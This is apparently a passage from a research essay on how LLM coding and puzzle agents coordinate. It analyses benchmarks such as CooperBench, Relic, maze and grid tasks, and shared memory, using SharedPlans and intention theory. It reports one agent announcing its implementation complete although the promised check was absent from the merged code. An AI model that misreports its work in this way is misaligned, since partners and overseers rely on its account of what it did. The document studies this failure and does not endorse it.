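Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 42 percent to wrong expectations about the partner, 32 percent to broken commitments and 26 percent to poor communication. These percentages depend heavily on judgement. When a language model classified the visible symptoms of all the failed runs, it labelled only 3.7 percent as broken commitments. The most common symptoms were duplicated work (33.2 percent) and incompatible designs (29.7 percent), either of which could result from an agent breaking a promise.

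In one example of poor communication, an agent noticed a clash and asked its partner which approach it would prefer. The partner never answered, and both carried on. The agents had neither mutual belief in a recipe nor an agreed way of finding one, so they lacked even a partial SharedPlan. Lochbaum's default rule that silence means acceptance doesn't help here, because the question didn't propose a specific approach for the partner to accept.

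In the example of a broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else in a function. It later said its implementation was complete, but the merged code didn't contain the check. A full SharedPlan requires the agent that takes on a subaction to intend to do it, and the group to mutually believe that it does. The partner believed the agent intended to add the check and relied on that belief, like the helicopter pilots in Tambe's exercises who waited for a scout that had crashed.

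The partner could not check the claim because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code. Levesque and colleagues made a similar point about contracts and concrete deliverables. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents paste the changed line into a message, or test the combined code before saying they have finished.

In the example of a wrong expectation, two agents were working on the same file. The first wrote that it would reorganise the file and call a function that its partner would supply, and the partner wrote that it would insert the code containing that function. Both described their plans clearly, but the first agent went ahead as if the partner's code would not exist, and the merged program failed. The first agent seems to have lacked an intention that its partner be able to do its part. That intention should have ruled out any edit the agent knew would displace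 the partner's code. Kate had an excuse for using up the mushrooms because nobody had told her that Dan needed them, but this agent had been told what its partner planned to do.

Khatua and colleagues speculate that training contributes to such failures by teaching models to look for evidence before believing what people tell them. That caution is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but an agent that can't see its partner's code has to rely on what the partner says is in it. Systems that explicitly predict a partner's beliefs, such as CoBel-World, may help an agent keep track of that information, but they don't make the agent act on it.

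A successful pair had to add support for editing several files at once and for running the editor in an isolated environment. One agent proposed to do the multi-file editing, including all the work on the underlying editor code, and asked its partner to leave that code alone. The partner confirmed that it would not touch it and would put the isolation feature in the command-line part of the program. This meets the main conditions for dividing up a task:

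- each subaction has an agent that has undertaken to do it;
- each agent has acknowledged the division over a reliable channel, so both have good grounds for mutual belief;
- the second agent has agreed to stay out of the first one's way, as it would if it intended that the first be able to do its part.

Neither agent needed to know how the other would write its code, and SharedPlans doesn't require this either. Khatua and colleagues found that such explicit agreements were rare and largely absent from the failed runs. This suggests agreeing helped, though agents may also find it easier to agree on tasks that divide neatly.

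### Promises that a program enforces

Du and colleagues' system, Relic, relies less on agents keeping their commitments. When agents run into problems, they propose working rules, and a program enforces the rules the group approves. For example, one team kept breaking the connections between parts of its software. It adopted a rule that before a change to those connections could go in, its author and a reviewer had to compare it with the written specification and provide up-to-date test results. The program enforced this rule 211 times, and the team amended it twice.

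On CooperBench, each agent in a Relic pair owned one feature and reviewed the other's changes. Both had to confirm the same merged version of the code before submitting. On the 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Relic pairs succeeded on 28, ordinary pairs on 13, and a single agent on 26. The two-task lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but the improvement over ordinary pairs is large. Much of that improvement may come from the final confirmation, which gives agents a chance to notice that promised code is missing while they can still add it.

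Du and colleagues isolated the effect of enforcement in another experiment, giving new agents on a new project either no rules, a set of rules as text, or the same rules enforced by the program. Agents with no rules passed 25.4 percent of the behavioural tests, those with rules as text passed 34.6 percent, and those with enforced rules passed 41.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between text and enforcement runs from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points, so the benefit of enforcement could be slight.

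In Grosz and Hunsberger's model, a group decision obliges the members to update their intentions. Relic attaches the obligation to a role, so it also binds a replacement agent that took no part in the decision. This approach is a practical substitute for commitment when a program can check what an agent was supposed to do. It wouldn't help an agent notice that its partner needs something the rules don't cover.

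### Is one agent a fair comparison?

The single agent in CooperBench reads both feature descriptions and can see all the code it has written. The difference between its score and a pair's score therefore includes the loss from dividing information between two agents, and even an excellent team might not avoid all of it.

In the revised version, which appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues address this by testing pairs of human developers. Under the same constraints, the human pairs solved about nine in ten tasks and the agents about three in ten, so the tasks evidently don't require one person to do everything. Measuring how much splitting the work lowers people's success rate would also require knowing how many tasks a single developer solves.

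The revised version also tests whether pairs fail because the individual agents can't write the code. Even on tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair about half the time. Some of these may be ordinary coding failures, since an agent that has solved a problem once may not solve it again. If each agent repeated its success 80 percent of the time, independently of its partner, even perfectly coordinated pairs would fail 36 percent of the time.

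*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives a sharper result for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 pairs of tasks designed to contradict each other. When the agents worked in parallel and had the reference tests, each agent's code passed its own tests 98 percent of the time, but the merged code passed only 38 percent. Hardly any of these failures came from an inability to write the code, though ordinary pairs of tasks would presumably clash less often.

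The tests in CooperBench are another source of unfairness. Du and colleagues audited them and excluded 183 of the 652 tasks because the tests contradicted the written description or depended on something it left unclear or unstated. In one case, a parameter is named "compress" in the description and "compression" in the tests. On the remaining tasks, GPT-5.5 still did better alone than as a pair, succeeding on 66.3 percent compared with 59.1 percent.

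The audit's exclusions increased Relic's lead over ordinary GPT-5.5 pairs from 11.5 points to 20 on the tasks where Relic had an official result. The pairs had passed 52 of the excluded tasks, compared with 21 for Relic. Du and colleagues carried out the audit while running their own system. Relic also used a different model from the pairs, so the comparison gives little evidence about the value of its rules.

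Whether one agent is the right comparison depends on why someone would use two. A company that owns both agents and has no secrets to keep between them can give the whole job to one, so it should compare the pair with a single agent. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams with enforced roles, found that teams help when a single agent struggles and hurt when it already does well. But if two companies' agents have to work together without revealing everything they know, no single agent can take over, so human pairs, or agents with a better way of organising their work, are a more useful standard.

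### Half a map each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of dividing information from the effect of having two agents. Two agents work on a six-by-six maze. Each gets a copy with a random half of the squares hidden, and together the two copies show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move before making it, but can describe the maze however they like. Another model then reads their conversation and extracts the route.

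Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models in three conditions:

1. one agent with the complete maze;
2. one agent with both incomplete copies;
3. two copies of the same model, each with one incomplete copy of the maze.

A route's score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that it covers. If the shortest path has eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, the score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

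About a third of the models did significantly worse with two incomplete copies of the maze than with the complete one, but nearly all did significantly worse as a pair than alone. Most models therefore had trouble mainly when they had to talk to another agent to get the other copy, not when they had to combine the two copies themselves.

One pair failed because the agents used different coordinate conventions. The first gave each square's row and then its column, and the second gave the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both conventions, so nothing alerted the agents to the mistake. Lochbaum required partners to have a description of each object that is good enough for the action. Each agent had one by its own standards, but the two descriptions referred to different squares, so the agents could agree to every sentence without having a common recipe.

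Stronger models often prevented this at the outset. In its first message, OpenAI's o3 specified how to describe the maze, gave the starting position, and asked for the missing information. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but proposed no coordinate system. When a stronger model took the first few turns and a weaker one then replaced it, the pair did much better than when the weaker model started. So an agent may be able to use a shared way of talking that it wouldn't have established itself.

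The mazes don't test commitment much, because the agents carry out each move as soon as they agree on it. They don't have to remember a promise for an hour or trust that a partner has kept one.

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, studied similar problems with four kinds of puzzle and an older model, GPT-4o. The success rates over 100 conversations each were:

- **34 percent** when one agent described a row of abstract figures for the other to reproduce;
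- **55 percent** when an agent with a map directed one that could move but had no map;
- **73 percent** when the agents filled in a grid together, one able to place only crosses and the other only circles;
- **80 percent** when they compared two versions of a scene and looked for differences.

Some failures came from misreading the screenshots the agents worked from, and others from how the agents worked together. Hernandez and Wilson observe that people tend to assume their partner sees what they see, whereas these agents complied too readily and kept repeating methods that had failed. Excessive compliance is a problem for any theory that builds mutual belief from acceptance, because an agent's "OK" is little evidence that it has checked a proposal if it would have said "OK" to almost anything.

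Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions aimed at each type of failure they had found, and average success rose from 60.5 to 70.5 percent. In CooperBench, improving the instructions brought only marginal gains. Better instructions may help more with the puzzles because agents can often see at once that a step hasn't worked. A coding agent doesn't discover that its partner misunderstood until after the merge, when it is too late to fix the mistake.

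### When messages help

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about communication. Their benchmark, ALEM, is a survival game in which agents explore, gather resources, build and fight. Some tasks require two or more agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a limited time. Agents also have specialities. A single setting determines how often non-specialists fail at a specialist's work, how long agents have for a handover and how often the whole team must act together.

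Tessera and colleagues scored ordinary achievements separately from those that need coordination. At the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 percent of the available reward for ordinary achievements and 17.5 percent for coordination. GPT-5.4 did nearly as well on ordinary achievements, with 11.8 percent, but got only 4.2 percent for coordination. Teams that mixed different models made more progress on ordinary tasks than teams of identical agents but coordinated less well.

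When Tessera and colleagues varied communication, memory and reasoning, communication made the biggest difference to coordination. This can be reconciled with CooperBench, and with the COOP² experiments, in which silent agents usually scored highest, because messages had different benefits and drawbacks in each setting. An ALEM agent sends its message along with an action, so talking doesn't use up a turn, whereas COOP² agents lost time by talking. An ALEM message that tells a partner where and when to strike can also bring an immediate reward. A CooperBench message often concerns code that the partner can't see, and an evaluation program later repairs much of the damage that silence would have caused.

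Knowing when to coordinate also mattered. At the hardest setting, the model Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7 percent of the coordination reward when it had only the rules of the ordinary game, and 8.8 percent when it also had the rules for coordination and cues showing what each target required. An agent may be able to act together with others and still not recognise that a task calls for it.

### Coordinating without knowing about a partner

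Agents can also coordinate without being told they have a partner. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store intermediate results. They described the store to each agent as part of its own workspace, but all four agents shared it.

Two of the agents had halves of one problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and each then had to report the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number. The run went as follows:

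1. Both agents looked in the store and found it empty.
2. The first worked out that its digits add up to 34 and stored this as C_B. The second stored 39 as C_A. These names came from their instructions.
3. Each looked at the store again and saw a name it had not written.
4. Each read the other's value, multiplied the two numbers and submitted 1,326, the correct answer.

With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another that a second researcher built independently. When each agent had a private store, they never did.

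The result depended on an ordinary sentence in the instructions that told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". In all 50 runs with that sentence, at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read a value another agent had written. Without it, this happened in only one run, because the agents had usually looked at the store before their partner wrote anything and didn't look again.

These agents satisfied almost none of the conditions for a SharedPlan. They didn't intend that a group do anything, had no mutual beliefs, and had not agreed who would do what. The first agent explained that it was saving its result because the other value had not been supplied. In effect, each agent left itself a useful note that another agent found. This was enough to multiply two numbers, but an agent that stopped saving its results would have had no reason to warn a partner it didn't know about.

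Reading another agent's value doesn't show that the reader found it useful. Two agents in the same run had unrelated problems, but both stored their answers under the name "eighth_term", and the second answer replaced the first. The first agent later read the stored value, 77, judged it wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. Abrahamsson and colleagues' measure counts this as access to another agent's entry, so they also report whether both partners reached the right joint answer.

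### Do these agents have intentions?

Khatua and colleagues describe agents as making and breaking promises. This leaves open whether an agent that writes "I will add the check" intends to add it. People often write such sentences, so a language model trained on their writing could produce one whether or not it was going to add the check.

Bratman's account suggests looking at what an agent does after it states an intention. An agent that promises to leave some code alone, turns down an otherwise convenient edit for that reason, and still leaves the code alone an hour later is behaving as if it had an intention. That may be all a designer needs to know to decide whether a partner can rely on the agent. It doesn't show whether the agent is conscious of intending anything, but SharedPlans doesn't require the agent to be.

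By this standard, the missing check has at least three possible explanations. The agent may never have intended to add it. It may have dropped the intention without telling its partner. Or it may have kept the intention and wrongly believed it had added the check. The announcement that the work was complete fits the second explanation least well but doesn't rule out any of the three. A duty to report dropped commitments would help in the second case. In the third, the agent thinks it has finished and has nothing to report, so it needs to check its own code.

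Experiments that change something and observe the effect are better evidence than transcripts. Abrahamsson and colleagues, following earlier research, distinguish signals that carry information about the sender from signals that change what the receiver does. In CooperBench, pairs that could exchange messages had fewer merge conflicts, so the agents probably acted on what their partners said about where they would edit. To that extent, it seems reasonable to attribute to the agents beliefs about their partners' plans. A more precise test would alter one detail of a message, such as a line number or a default value, and check whether the receiver's code changed to match.

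The shared-memory study supports only the conclusion that each agent treated a stored number as correct and used it. The agents' correct answers don't show that they intended to help each other. The importance of one sentence in the instructions doesn't rule out intentions altogether, though. If Dan looks in the fridge again only because a note on the door told him to, he still intends to look, but it doesn't follow that he intends to find out what Kate left for him.

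Programmers of AgentSpeak agents can inspect a list of the agent's beliefs. A language model has no such list, so any attribution of belief or intention must be based on how the agent behaves when circumstances change. That attribution may be right for one kind of promise and wrong for another. The evidence from CooperBench suggests that an agent's stated intention is a better guide to which lines it will edit than to what the finished code will do.
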